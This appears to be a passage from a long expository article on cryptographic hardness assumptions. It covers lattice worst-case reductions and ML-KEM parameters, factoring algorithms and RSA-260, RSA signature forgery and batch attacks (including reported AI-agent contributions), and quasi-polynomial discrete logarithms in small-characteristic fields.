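The worst-case problems are easier than NP-complete problems in one respect, because there are short proofs for both answers to "does this lattice have a short vector?" A short vector proves that the answer is yes. A proof that the answer is no can consist of n independent vectors of the dual lattice, each of length at most ℓ. Any nonzero vector of the original lattice has a nonzero inner product with at least one of them, and because that inner product is a whole number, the vector has length at least 1/ℓ. A theorem of Wojciech Banaszczyk guarantees that suitable dual vectors exist with ℓ at most n divided by the length of the shortest nonzero lattice vector, so the proof gives a lower bound within a factor n of that length.

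GapSVP with factor n is thus in both NP and coNP, and Dorit Aharonov and Regev proved the same for √n. If GapSVP were NP-hard at these factors, NP would equal coNP. Ajtai's and Regev's reductions need factors of about n or more, so they almost certainly can't be used to base cryptography on NP-hardness. As with factoring, this doesn't suggest that the problems are easy.

### Losses at real key sizes

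The reductions are also extremely inefficient. In Regev's reduction, each of the 3n rounds must produce a polynomial number of new vectors, and each vector requires many calls to the LWE solver. If the solver can only tell LWE equations from random ones, finding a single secret takes up to n·q guesses, and each guess must be tested many times if the solver is unreliable.

*Another Look at Tightness II* (2016), by Sanjit Chatterjee, Neal Koblitz, Alfred Menezes and Palash Sarkar, puts the number of calls to the LWE solver at 2⁵⁰⁴ for n = 1,024. A factor of about 2¹²⁰ comes from the structure of the reduction, and the other 2³⁸⁴ from allowing for a solver that works for one secret in 2¹²⁸ with an advantage of 2⁻¹²⁸. The heuristic estimate that Fernandez cites for finding the exact shortest vector, 2^(0.292n), gives about 2²⁹⁹ steps. An LWE solver that succeeded so rarely would therefore not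 lead to a faster lattice algorithm at this size, even if it ran instantly.

The reduction gives little assurance even against a solver that always succeeds. For unstructured LWE with the dimension and modulus of ML-KEM-768 (n = 768 and q = 3,329) and the smallest errors Regev's theorem allows, the approximation factor n/α is about 46,000, ignoring logarithms. An ordinary computer can run block reduction, an extension of LLL, with blocks of 50 dimensions. A standard heuristic predicts that this finds vectors about 1,500 times as long as the shortest in a typical lattice of dimension 768. Block reduction may do worse on the hardest lattices, but the lattice problem that is supposed to support the cryptosystem is probably easy at this size. Koblitz and three co-authors reached a similar conclusion about the reduction for Ring-LWE in 2022.

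The theorem doesn't cover the errors that ML-KEM uses. Smart notes in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that the theorem's condition αq > 2√n fails for both Kyber and Dilithium, the designs that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. At n = 768, the condition requires a standard deviation of about 22, but the errors in ML-KEM-768 lie between −2 and 2.

Small errors can make LWE easy if the attacker has enough equations. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge observed that when every error is between −2 and 2, the product of (b − ⟨a, s⟩ − e) over the five possible values of e is zero. This gives an equation of degree 5 in the coordinates of s. Treating each product of coordinates as a new unknown makes the system linear, but at n = 768 it has about 2.3 trillion unknowns. An attacker would need about as many equations, and an ML-KEM-768 public key supplies only 768.

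Micciancio and Regev gave the usual defence of the reductions in a 2009 survey, arguing that a reduction shows that a design has no fundamental flaw, because any attack must stop working as the parameters grow unless the worst-case problem is easy. They accepted that designers should choose key sizes by studying the best known attacks, since sizes based on the proof would be too conservative. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, likewise say that designers tune the parameters to put LWE out of reach of any attacker they can think of. Some of the loss also comes from carelessly chosen constants. Sarkar and Subhadip Singha showed that Regev's choice of threshold in one statistical test made the reduction meaningful only in dimensions around 400,000, and that a different threshold works in much smaller ones.

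The defence is reasonable for the general form of LWE. A mathematician who found a polynomial-time algorithm for LWE with large errors would also have a quantum algorithm for certain approximation problems on every lattice. But she could break ML-KEM at the parameter sizes it actually uses without learning anything new about worst-case lattices, so confidence in those sizes has to come from the failure of attacks.

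### Structured lattices

Unstructured LWE in dimension 768 needs a matrix of 589,824 random numbers. ML-KEM-768 builds its matrix from nine polynomials with 256 coefficients each, or 2,304 numbers. Each polynomial fills a block in which every row is a rotation of the one before, with the sign of the wrapped-around entry flipped. Ring-LWE uses a single polynomial for the whole matrix, while Module-LWE, the version in ML-KEM, uses a small grid of them.

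The worst-case guarantees for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE cover only lattices with a matching symmetry. Vadim Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev reduced approximate SVP on ideal lattices to Ring-LWE. If an ideal lattice contains (x₁, …, xₙ), it also contains (x₂, …, xₙ, −x₁). Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé proved a similar theorem for Module-LWE and module lattices, whose vectors consist of several blocks that can all be shifted this way at once to give another vector in the lattice. These guarantees are useless if approximate SVP turns out to be easy on such symmetric lattices.

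GapSVP does become easy in ideal lattices at the factors cryptography uses. All n rotations of the shortest vector are equally short, so the volume of the lattice's basic cell determines their length to within a factor of √n. The guarantee for Ring-LWE therefore has to rely on the difficulty of finding the vectors.

Between 2014 and 2017, researchers found quantum algorithms that exploit the symmetry further. Some ideal lattices consist of all the multiples of a single ring element g, called a generator. Quantum algorithms can find a generator in polynomial time, but it is usually very long, because it equals g times a unit (an element with an inverse in the ring). Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas, Peikert and Regev showed how to remove the unit in cyclotomic rings, the type that ML-KEM uses. Taking logarithms turns multiplication by units into addition of vectors from another lattice, for which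 mathematicians know a good basis. Rounding with this basis recovers a short generator if one exists. This method broke several schemes whose private key was a short generator.

Cramer, Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski extended the method to every ideal lattice in these rings, with an approximation factor of exp(Õ(√n)). This is far smaller than LLL's guarantee but larger than any polynomial once n is large. At n = 256, e^√n is about 9 million even without the hidden logarithmic factors, while n^1.5 is 4,096. The algorithm also doesn't apply to the module lattices behind ML-KEM, which have no single generator. Even a much better algorithm for ideal lattices would not automatically break Ring-LWE, because the known reduction only shows that an algorithm for Ring-LWE would yield one for ideal lattices. In 2026 researchers published further attacks that exploit lattice structure, including one on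 the signature scheme HAWK.

### The dihedral coset problem as a target

Attackers can also use reductions to find promising targets. In 2002 Regev reduced a version of the shortest vector problem to the dihedral coset problem, in which the attacker has to find d from many quantum states. Each state is a superposition of (0, x) and (1, x + d) modulo N, and only x varies between states. Regev produces such states by preparing a superposition of many lattice points and measuring their positions coarsely. When the measurement leaves two points, their difference is the short vector.

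A Fourier transform and a measurement convert each state into a random but known label y and a qubit that depends on yd/N. A qubit with label N/2 would reveal whether d is odd. Greg Kuperberg's algorithm combines qubits in pairs to cancel the low-order bits of their labels until it obtains a qubit with this label, which takes 2^(O(√log N)) steps. In Regev's reduction, however, N has about n² bits, so the lattice attack takes 2^(O(n)) steps, which is no real improvement on existing attacks.

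In 2018 Brakerski, Elena Kirshanova, Stehlé and Weiqiang Wen proved that LWE is equivalent, for quantum computers, to a version of the problem with longer superpositions. Wen and Jinwei Zheng did the same for Module-LWE in 2026, using a structured version. *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM's Foundation a New Quantum Target* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Wen and Zheng invited others to attack the structured version because it might be easier than the unstructured one. Fernandez found that the bound in Wen and Zheng's paper gives no guarantee for ML-KEM's ring and modulus, so even a fast algorithm for the structured version might not lead to an attack on ML-KEM through this equivalence.

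Yilei Chen's withdrawn 2024 algorithm for LWE would have approximated the shortest vector in every lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in its ninth step, which Chen couldn't fix.

In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s inspired Shor's algorithm, claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Nine days after *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) first reported the claim, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry published a proof that the method keeps too little of each label, so it either fails or takes at least about 2^(n/9) steps. Simon defended his algorithm in October, but Fernandez concludes that his reply doesn't remove the obstacle, and adds that refuting one algorithm doesn't show that the problem is hard.

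## Factoring, and the difference between an asymptotic and a practical break

No theorem like Regev's supports RSA, so confidence in it depends on the record of attempts to factor large numbers. Mathematicians found the first subexponential methods in the 1970s and the number field sieve around 1990. Nobody has since published a method whose running time grows more slowly as numbers get larger, although the sieve keeps getting faster to run.

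### Two squares with the same remainder

The main factoring methods all look for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. As with Rabin's scheme, the greatest common divisor of x − y and N is then a proper factor of N, unless x equals y or −y modulo N.

Take N = 4,181, whose square root is about 64.7. The next three squares give:

- 65² − 4,181 = 44 = 2² · 11
- 66² − 4,181 = 175 = 5² · 7
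- 67² − 4,181 = 308 = 2² · 7 · 11

None of these differences is a square, but their product is, because every prime appears in it an even number of times: 2⁴ · 5² · 7² · 11² = 1,540². The product 65 · 66 · 67 is 3,122 modulo 4,181, so 3,122² and 1,540² leave the same remainder when divided by 4,181. The greatest common divisor of 3,122 − 1,540 = 1,582 and 4,181 is 113, which gives the factorization 4,181 = 37 · 113.

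A program does the same for large N by collecting smooth values, those with no prime factor above a chosen bound B. It records whether each prime appears an odd or even number of times in each value's factorization. It then solves a system of linear equations modulo 2 to find a set of values whose product is a square. If there are k primes up to B, any k + 1 smooth values contain such a set.

Raising B makes smooth values more common, but the program then needs more of them. If the values have u times as many digits as B, roughly one in u^u is smooth. When B has ten digits, that is about one in ten billion for 100-digit values and one in 3,000 for 50-digit values. Most of the progress in factoring has come from making the values smaller or finding the smooth ones faster.

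### From continued fractions to the number field sieve

Michael Morrison and John Brillhart used continued fractions in 1970 to factor 2¹²⁸ + 1, which has 39 digits. The continued fraction of √N gives fractions p/q so close to √N that p² − Nq² has only about half as many digits as N. For example, 194/3 is close to √4,181, and 194² − 4,181 · 3² = 7. The method takes about L[1/2, 1.414] steps, but it has to test each value of p² − Nq² separately for small prime factors.

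Carl Pomerance's quadratic sieve of 1981 returns to x² − N for consecutive values of x, as in the example. These values are slightly larger, but their prime factors recur at regular intervals. Since 7 divides the value at x = 66, it also divides the values at 73, 80, 87 and so on. The program can go directly to those positions, which lowers the running time to about L[1/2, 1].

The number field sieve began with an idea of John Pollard's in 1988 for numbers of a special form. To apply it to 4,181, we can write the number in base 16, as 16³ + 5 · 16 + 5. The polynomial f(x) = x³ + 5x + 5 then equals 4,181 at x = 16, so a root of f behaves like 16 in calculations modulo 4,181. For each pair of small numbers a and b, the program tests whether a − 16b and a³ + 5ab² + 5b³ are both smooth. For example, the pair (1, 1) gives −15 and 11. Each pair that passes links a product in the ordinary integers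 to a product in a number system that contains the root of f, and combining enough of these pairs again gives two squares with the same remainder.

For an n-bit N, the quadratic sieve tests values of about n/2 bits. The number field sieve slowly raises the degree of f as N grows, so the length of the values it tests grows only like n^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. This lowers the exponent in L-notation from 1/2 to 1/3.

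Don Coppersmith reduced the constant from 1.923 to 1.902 in 1993 by using many polynomials at once, but nobody has lowered the exponent of 1/3. The quadratic sieve still works best for numbers of up to about 300 to 350 bits, according to *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA* (2026).

### RSA-129 and later records

In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* carried a message encrypted with a 129-digit RSA modulus and a $100 prize for decrypting it. Rivest estimated that factoring the number, later called RSA-129, would take 40 quadrillion years. Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland factored it and decrypted the message in April 1994, after some 600 volunteers had run the quadratic sieve on their computers for eight months.

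The inventors of RSA had a much better estimate available. Their 1978 paper includes a formula from Richard Schroeppel, L[1/2, 1] without the o(1) term, which gives about 19,000 years for RSA-129 at a million operations per second. The 1994 computation took about 5,000 MIPS-years, where a MIPS-year is a year's work at a million instructions per second, so the formula was roughly right. The volunteers finished in months because they shared the work.

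| Year | Number | Bits | Method | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | RSA-129 | 426 | Quadratic sieve | 5,000 MIPS-years |
| 1999 | RSA-155 | 512 | Number field sieve | 8,000 MIPS-years |
| 2009 | RSA-768 | 768 | Number field sieve | 2,000 core-years |
| 2020 | RSA-250 | 829 | Number field sieve | 2,700 core-years |
| 2026 | RSA-260 | 862 | Number field sieve | 4,900 GPU-days |

By Schroeppel's formula, RSA-155 should have taken about 100 times as much work to factor as RSA-129. With the number field sieve, it took only 1.6 times as much. The quadratic sieve also now takes much less computing time. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026), which describes factoring RSA-155 with the quadratic sieve on graphics processors (GPUs), cites a figure of 256 core-hours, or about eleven days on a single processor core, for factoring RSA-130 with an existing program. RSA-130 is one digit longer than RSA-129.

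RSA-250 held the record until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the computation found 8.3 billion distinct relations and solved a linear system with 656 million rows. It took about two weeks and cost the equivalent of $414,000. Lu used the ordinary number field sieve, and AI coding agents helped move the work onto GPUs and tune it. He estimates that his sieving was about ten times cheaper than the previous public state of the art.

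The running-time formula gives a rough estimate of the work needed to break larger keys. Factoring a 1,024-bit number should take about 200 times as long as factoring RSA-250, or 540,000 core-years on the same hardware. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) gives a consistent range of 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years. At Lu's prices, this would cost about $30 million, ignoring the extra memory. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 90 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260, and at the same prices would cost hundreds of times the world's annual economic output.

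### Asymptotic breaks at real key sizes

In the table below, every row after the first describes a hypothetical algorithm. Each would be an asymptotic break, because its running time would grow much more slowly than cryptographers assume is possible. The figures leave out lower-order terms, and n is the key length in bits.

| Running time | 1,024 bits | 2,048 bits | 4,096 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
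| Number field sieve, L[1/3, 1.923] | 2⁸⁷ | 2¹¹⁷ | 2¹⁵⁷ |
| L[1/4, 3] | 2⁹² | 2¹¹⁷ | 2¹⁵⁰ |
| n^(log₂ n) | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹²¹ | 2¹⁴⁴ |
| n^(½ log₂ n) | 2⁵⁰ | 2⁶¹ | 2⁷² |
| n¹⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹¹⁰ | 2¹²⁰ |
| n⁵ | 2⁵⁰ | 2⁵⁵ | 2⁶⁰ |
| 2⁶⁰ · n⁵ | 2¹¹⁰ | 2¹¹⁵ | 2¹²⁰ |

An algorithm that factors n-bit numbers in n^(log₂ n) steps would refute the stronger form of the factoring assumption, which holds that factoring takes at least 2^(n^δ) steps for some fixed δ above 0. It would not refute the weaker form, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. It would also not make 2,048-bit keys easier to factor in practice, because each would take 2¹²¹ steps. Halving the algorithm's exponent would reduce that to about 2⁶¹. Factoring RSA-260 took about 2⁸⁰ steps by the same kind of count, so the improved algorithm would be a practical break as well.

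A polynomial-time factoring algorithm could still be useless in practice. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA* calculates that an algorithm taking n¹⁰ steps to factor an n-bit number would need 41 million years at 2,048 bits on a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations per second. To make an attacker perform 2¹²⁸ steps, however, keys would need about 7,100 bits if factoring took n¹⁰ steps, and about 51 million bits (six megabytes) if it took n⁵. A constant factor of 2⁶⁰ would make the n⁵ algorithm impractical at today's key sizes, but later researchers often reduce such constants.

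A claim from November 2026 shows how far theory and practice can differ. The estimated running times of the sieves depend on the unproven assumption that the values they test are smooth about as often as random numbers of the same size. In 1992, Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance proved a bound of L[1/2, 1] for a different algorithm without any such assumption. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), Google announced on 25 November that Cogentic, a system of AI agents, had proved a bound of L[1/3, 105]. Google said Cogentic had also formalised the proof in Lean, but the company had not yet released the files.

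If the proof is correct, it is the first improvement in the proven bound in 34 years. But for a 2,048-bit number, the new bound, L[1/3, 105], is about 2⁶³⁸² steps, while trial division takes at most 2¹⁰²⁴. The new bound falls below the old one only once numbers reach around 60 trillion bits. It also doesn't lower the exponent that researchers already expected from the number field sieve.

A day earlier, Aaronson had written on his blog that he had repeatedly heard rumours of a polynomial-time factoring algorithm at OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that he later struck out the comment and asked people not to treat it as confirmation. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the papers Anthropic released on 30 November concerned lattices and posed no immediate threat to encryption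 in use.

### Forging signatures without factoring

Real keys can also become weaker while the exponent stays at 1/3. To sign a message m, the owner of an RSA key computes a number s such that s^e ≡ m (mod N), where e is part of the public key. Multiplying the signatures on 6 and 35 therefore gives a valid signature on 210. An attacker who can get many numbers signed may be able to combine those signatures into one on a message the owner never saw.

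In 2007, Joux, Naccache and Thomé combined this idea with the number field sieve. Given enough suitable signatures, an attacker can forge new ones in about L[1/3, 1.526] steps. Lowering the constant from 1.923 to 1.526 reduces the formula's value at 2,048 bits from 2¹¹⁷ to 2⁹³.

In 2026, researchers at UC San Diego and the French institute Inria used an attack of this kind to forge 1,024-bit signatures with 1,380 core-years of computation, a few hundred times less than factoring the key would take. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives their estimates as 2⁶⁵ operations for the attack and 2⁸⁰ for factoring at 1,024 bits, and 2⁹⁰ and 2¹¹² at 2,048 bits. The factoring figures are lower than those in the table above because estimates of this kind use a formula calibrated against real computations.

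The attack needs a device that signs raw numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, points out that RSA signatures normally include formatting or padding, and that a forger does not learn the private key. Some services do sign raw numbers, including Privacy Pass, which lets people prove they have passed a check without revealing who they are. An attacker would need about 2⁴³ Privacy Pass tokens, which Nadia Heninger, one of the researchers, compared to a day's traffic at Cloudflare. The team wrote all its code by hand and used no GPUs, and Heninger thought AI tools and GPUs would almost certainly make the attack cheaper.

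In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with researchers from the same two institutions, had done so. They also extended the attack to signatures with fixed padding, where the signer adds the same digits to every message. This padding is meant to prevent forgeries, since the product of two padded messages rarely has the right padding. Researchers already knew it was weak when the message takes up more than a third of the block. Bernstein, Heninger and Lange, in *Cryptanalytic threats to RSA*, describe a 2001 attack that finds four padded messages where the product of the first two equals the product of the last two modulo N. An attacker who has signatures on three of them can compute the fourth, but can't freely choose what the forged message says.

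According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды*, the agents showed that fixed padding no longer makes forgery harder once the attacker controls about half the block. Their method improves on the best previous attack at 1,024 bits by a factor of 1,600. An implementation used 3.5 times less processor time and less than a thousandth of the computation needed to factor the key. If the 3.5-fold reduction is relative to the earlier 1,380 core-years, the forgery took about 400 core-years.

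The attack is far slower than the article's title suggests with its claim that outdated encryption was "cracked in seconds". The title of Antipov (2026), *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, gives a figure of four billion queries for one forgery. A device that produces 1,000 signatures per second would need 46 days to answer them. The attack also does not work on the most common signature formats. They sign a hash of the message, typically 256 bits long, which is only an eighth of the block for a 2,048-bit key.

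### Factoring many keys at once

DeepMind's second result concerns attackers who want to factor many keys of the same length. In the number field sieve, an attacker can share much of the work between keys. To factor 4,187 as well as 4,181, she can write 4,187 as 16³ + 5 · 16 + 11. The polynomial is different, but she still has to test the same numbers a − 16b, so she can find the smooth ones once and reuse them for every key.

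In *Batch NFS*, Bernstein and Lange (2014) calculated how much this saves. They use the area-time product, which is the size of the machine multiplied by its running time, and write L for L[1/3, 1]. The best known area-time product is L^1.976 for a single key, but it falls to L^1.704 per key in a batch of L^0.5 keys. At 1,024 bits, ignoring lower-order terms, that is a drop from 2⁸⁹ to 2⁷⁷ per key in a batch of about six million keys. The whole batch still requires about 2⁹⁹, so the method doesn't help someone who wants only one key.

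The DeepMind agents' algorithm reduces the average work needed to attack each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of 30 compared with earlier techniques, and it also reduces the work asymptotically. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

Batch attacks undermine one common way of choosing key sizes. Bernstein (2015) describes designers who are satisfied if an attack costs more than the attacker can gain. A key that protects $10,000 might seem safe if factoring it costs $30 million. But if the attacker can share most of that cost among a million such keys, designers have to compare it with the keys' combined value. Bernstein himself prefers to give the attacker at most a one-in-a-billion chance of success with the available resources.

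Hardware designers have also reduced the estimated cost of attacking 1,024-bit keys without improving the algorithm's growth rate. In 2003, Shamir and Tromer's *On the Cost of Factoring RSA-1024* proposed a custom chip for the sieving step and estimated that $10 million worth of these chips could complete it in less than a year. Nobody is publicly known to have built such a machine.

### Why an asymptotic break would still matter

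An algorithm that factored n-bit numbers in n^(log₂ n) steps would be too slow to break a 2,048-bit RSA key, but it would remove much of the reason for trusting RSA. The main evidence that factoring is hard is that people have looked for better methods for decades and have not got below L[1/3]. Such an algorithm would show that progress had stalled because of the limits of the people searching. Key-length recommendations would also lose their basis, because they extrapolate from the growth rate of the number field sieve. The recommended lengths might still be adequate, but nobody would know for how long.

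The first version of a new method is also rarely the best. The original analysis of the number field sieve for general numbers gave a constant of 2.080, or about 2¹²⁶ steps at 2,048 bits, and researchers soon reduced it to 1.923, or about 2¹¹⁷ steps. The method set the factoring record with RSA-130 in 1996 and has held it since, though some had doubted that it would ever be practical for ordinary RSA numbers. For discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic, a surprising improvement in 2013 led to a quasi-polynomial algorithm within months.

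Improvements do not always continue, however. After the early 1990s, the number field sieve became faster mainly through better software and hardware. Most AI contributions to factoring in 2026, such as Lu's GPU code, were of the same kind, and none is publicly known to have lowered the exponent 1/3. After an asymptotic break, users would therefore have to decide whether to replace their keys without knowing whether a practical attack was months or decades away. Anyone who had recorded users' encrypted messages could decrypt them once an attack became practical.

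## The collapse of discrete logarithms in small characteristic

For almost thirty years, discrete logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic seemed about as hard as factoring, because the best known algorithms for both took L[1/3] steps, though with different constants. In February 2013, Antoine Joux lowered the exponent for these fields to 1/4. By June, he and three colleagues had found a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

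### Finite fields and their characteristic

In the discrete logarithm problem, the attacker receives two elements g and h = g^x of a group and has to find x. The group here consists of the nonzero elements of a finite field, which is a finite set with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The number of elements in the field is always a power pⁿ of a prime p, which is called the field's characteristic.

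If n = 1, the field consists of the whole numbers modulo p. Otherwise, its elements are polynomials of degree below n with coefficients modulo p, and a fixed rule reduces any product of degree n or more to a polynomial of degree below n. For example, with p = 2 and n = 3, the rule x³ = x + 1 gives a field with 2³ elements. The powers of x, starting from the first, are x, x², x + 1, x² + x, x² + x + 1, x² + 1 and 1, so the logarithm of x² + 1 to base x is 6.

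A field has small characteristic if p is tiny compared with the number of elements. In cryptography p was usually 2 or 3. Characteristic 2 is convenient for hardware because adding two polynomials only requires comparing their bits. Squaring is also fast, because (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v² and the middle term is zero.

### Index calculus

The fast algorithms all use a method called index calculus. Suppose the attacker wants the logarithm of 41 to the base 2, modulo 107:

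1. She chooses a factor base of small elements, here the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7.
2. She looks for relations, which are powers of 2 that factor completely over the factor base. Modulo 107, 2⁷ is 21 = 3 · 7, 2¹¹ is 15 = 3 · 5, and 2⁵⁴ is 105 = 3 · 5 · 7. Each relation is a linear equation in the logarithms, such as log 3 + log 7 = 7. Solving the equations modulo 106 gives log 3 = 70, log 5 = 47 and log 7 = 43.
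3. She connects the target to the factor base. Since 2³ · 41 = 328, which is 7 modulo 107, log 41 = 43 − 3 = 40.

With large numbers, the third step needs a descent. The attacker writes the target as a product of somewhat smaller elements, rewrites each of those in the same way, and repeats this until only members of the factor base remain. In fields of small characteristic, low-degree polynomials replace small primes.

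The basic version takes about L[1/2, 1.414] steps, because random elements rarely factor into small ones. In 1984, Don Coppersmith found the first L[1/3] method, for characteristic 2. It used the identity (u + v)² = u² + v² to obtain relations between polynomials of much lower degree. Its constant was between 1.526 and 1.587, depending on the field. Leonard Adleman's function field sieve of 1994 extended the approach to other small characteristics, and later versions had a constant of 1.526. In *Indiscreet logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic* (2016), Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel describe progress between Coppersmith's algorithm and 2013 as essentially static.

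### A polynomial that always splits

Earlier algorithms generated polynomials and relied on some of them happening to factor well. The 2013 algorithms start with one that always does. If q is a power of the characteristic, X^q − X is the product of X − a over all q elements a of the field with q elements. For q = 5,

X⁵ − X = X(X − 1)(X − 2)(X − 3)(X − 4), with coefficients modulo 5.

This becomes a relation if X⁵ also equals something simple. For example, the field with 5⁴ elements can be defined by the rule x⁴ = 2. Then x⁵ = 2x, so x⁵ − x is just x. Dividing both sides of the identity by x leaves (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) = 1, so the attacker knows, without any search, that the logarithms of these four elements add up to zero.

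To get more relations, she replaces X with fractions (aX + b)/(cX + d), whose coefficients come from the field with q² elements, and clears the denominators. One side is still a product of at most q + 1 linear polynomials. On the other side, she uses the field's rule to replace X^q with a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most 2, which leaves a polynomial of degree at most 3. About one in six random cubics splits into linear factors. For q = 64, there are 262,208 essentially different substitutions, which should give about 44,000 relations for 4,096 unknown logarithms. By contrast, a random polynomial of degree 65 over the same field splits into linear factors about once in 10⁹¹ attempts.

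Two groups found this independently. *On the Function Field Sieve and the Impact of Higher Splitting Probabilities* (Göloğlu, Granger and colleagues, 2013), submitted on 20 February 2013, gave a heuristic polynomial-time method for finding the logarithms of polynomials of degree one and two, for fields with a subfield of suitable size. Its method for arbitrary logarithms still took L[1/3] steps, but with a constant as low as 0.763. In Joux's *A new index calculus algorithm* (2013), submitted the next day, finding relations was no longer the slow part, so the running time depended on the descent. Joux combined the older descent, which works best at high degrees, with a method of solving polynomial equations that works best at low degrees. Balancing the two gave a running time of L[1/4].

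### Halving the degree

Four months later, Barbulescu, Gaudry and colleagues used the same identity for the descent in *A quasi-polynomial algorithm for discrete logarithm in finite fields of small characteristic* (2013). To find the logarithm of a polynomial P of degree D, the attacker substitutes P for X in the identity. One side becomes a product of polynomials P + v, where each v is a constant. The other side has degree at most 3D, and with a fixed probability all its factors have degree at most D/2. There are only about q² possible constants v, so the attacker can collect more relations than unknowns and solve for P alone.

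Barbulescu and colleagues tested a single step on a polynomial of degree 10, in a field of degree 53 over the field with 53² elements. They needed 2,810 relations to express it through polynomials of degree 6 or less. About 3.9% of the substitutions they tried gave a relation, so they had enough after trying 71,944 of the 148,930.

Each step replaces one polynomial with up to about q²D others, but a polynomial of degree 1,024 becomes linear after its degree is halved only ten times. The whole descent in a field of degree k therefore involves roughly (q²k)^(log₂ k) polynomials, which is quasi-polynomial in the length of the input when q is about as large as k.

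The analysis relied on three unproven assumptions, including that the polynomials to be factored behave like random ones. Qi Cheng, Daqing Wan and Jincheng Zhuang soon pointed out that the step always fails for certain polynomials, now known as traps. Barbulescu and colleagues showed how to express the logarithm of a trap in terms of the logarithms of polynomials that are not traps.

In April 2014, Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel presented a different quasi-polynomial descent. Over a larger field, a polynomial of degree 2d splits into d quadratics. They write one of these quadratics as a product of at most q + 2 linear factors, then multiply each factor by its conjugates to return to the original field. This gives at most q + 2 polynomials of degree d or less, far fewer than in the first algorithm. The proof needs no assumption about random behaviour, but it requires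 the field to have a rule of the right form. Such rules are easy to find in practice, although nobody could prove that they always exist.

*Discrete logarithms in quasi-polynomial time in finite fields of fixed characteristic* (Kleinjung and Wesolowski, 2019) avoided the problem by representing the field with points on an elliptic curve. Raising the coordinates of these points to the power q has the same effect as adding a fixed point. The paper proved that a suitable curve exists for a slightly larger field containing the original one. Its algorithm finds discrete logarithms in a field with pⁿ elements in expected time (pn)^(2 log₂ n + O(1)), for every p and n. The best previously proven bound was L[1/2], by Pomerance in 1987. *A provably quasi-polynomial algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem in finite fields* (2022) gave another proof.

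### Record computations

| Date | Bits | Computed by | Growth of the algorithm used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 127 | Coppersmith | L[1/3] |
| 2005 | 613 | Joux and Lercier | L[1/3] |
| 2012 | 923 | Hayashi and co-authors | L[1/3] |
| 11 February 2013 | 1,778 | Joux | L[1/4] |
| 22 March 2013 | 4,080 | Joux | L[1/4] |
| 11 April 2013 | 6,120 | Göloğlu and co-authors | L[1/4] |
| 31 January 2014 | 9,234 | Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel | L[1/4] |
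| 28 May 2019 | 30,750 | Granger and four co-authors | Quasi-polynomial |

The 923-bit field has characteristic 3, and the others have characteristic 2. Some of the improvement during 2013 came from better use of the new ideas. Göloğlu, Granger and colleagues (2013) report in *Solving a 6120-bit DLP on a Desktop Computer* that their computation took 750 core-hours, 5% of what Joux had needed for 4,080 bits three weeks earlier.

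The 9,234-bit computation took 45 core-years. The latest, which Granger, Kleinjung and colleagues (2020) describe in *Computation of a 30750-Bit Binary Field Discrete Logarithm*, took 2,900 core-years, or about 2⁶⁸ processor cycles. At that size, the formula for the function field sieve gives about 2²⁸³ steps. The bound that Kleinjung and Wesolowski proved is larger still, about 2⁴⁷⁴ if we ignore the O(1) term, so no one could have concluded from the theorem alone that the computation was feasible.

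These records make discrete logarithms in a typical field of the same size look easier than they are, because the teams chose fields with helpful symmetries. The number 30,750 equals 3 · 10 · (2¹⁰ + 1), and the resulting symmetry reduced the factor base from about a billion elements to 349,185. In the 2016 survey's list of records, the largest field without this kind of structure has 4,404 bits.

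The new algorithms are practical breaks, and they refuted the stronger form of the hardness assumption, which rules out quasi-polynomial attacks. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is still open, but Granger and colleagues think one is far more likely to be found than before 2013. In principle, cryptographers could keep using these fields with much longer keys. Anne Canteaut and co-authors proposed such an encryption scheme, with fields of about 16,000 bits for 80-bit security and four million bits for 128-bit security. Granger and colleagues think fields of these sizes are much more secure than claimed, but also that they make the scheme far too slow.

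### Pairings rated at 128 bits

The main users of these fields in 2013 were designers of pairing-based cryptography. A pairing maps two points on an elliptic curve to an element of a finite field, and multiplying either point by x raises the result to the power x. Cryptographers used pairings for identity-based encryption and to let three people agree on a key with one message each. But a pairing also turns a discrete logarithm on the curve into one in the field, so these schemes are secure only if both are hard to compute.

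One popular curve led to a field with 2^(4·1223) elements, each 4,892 bits long. Designers rated the curve at 128-bit security, meaning that an attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The rating was reasonable at the time, since the function field sieve formula gives about 2¹³⁴ steps.

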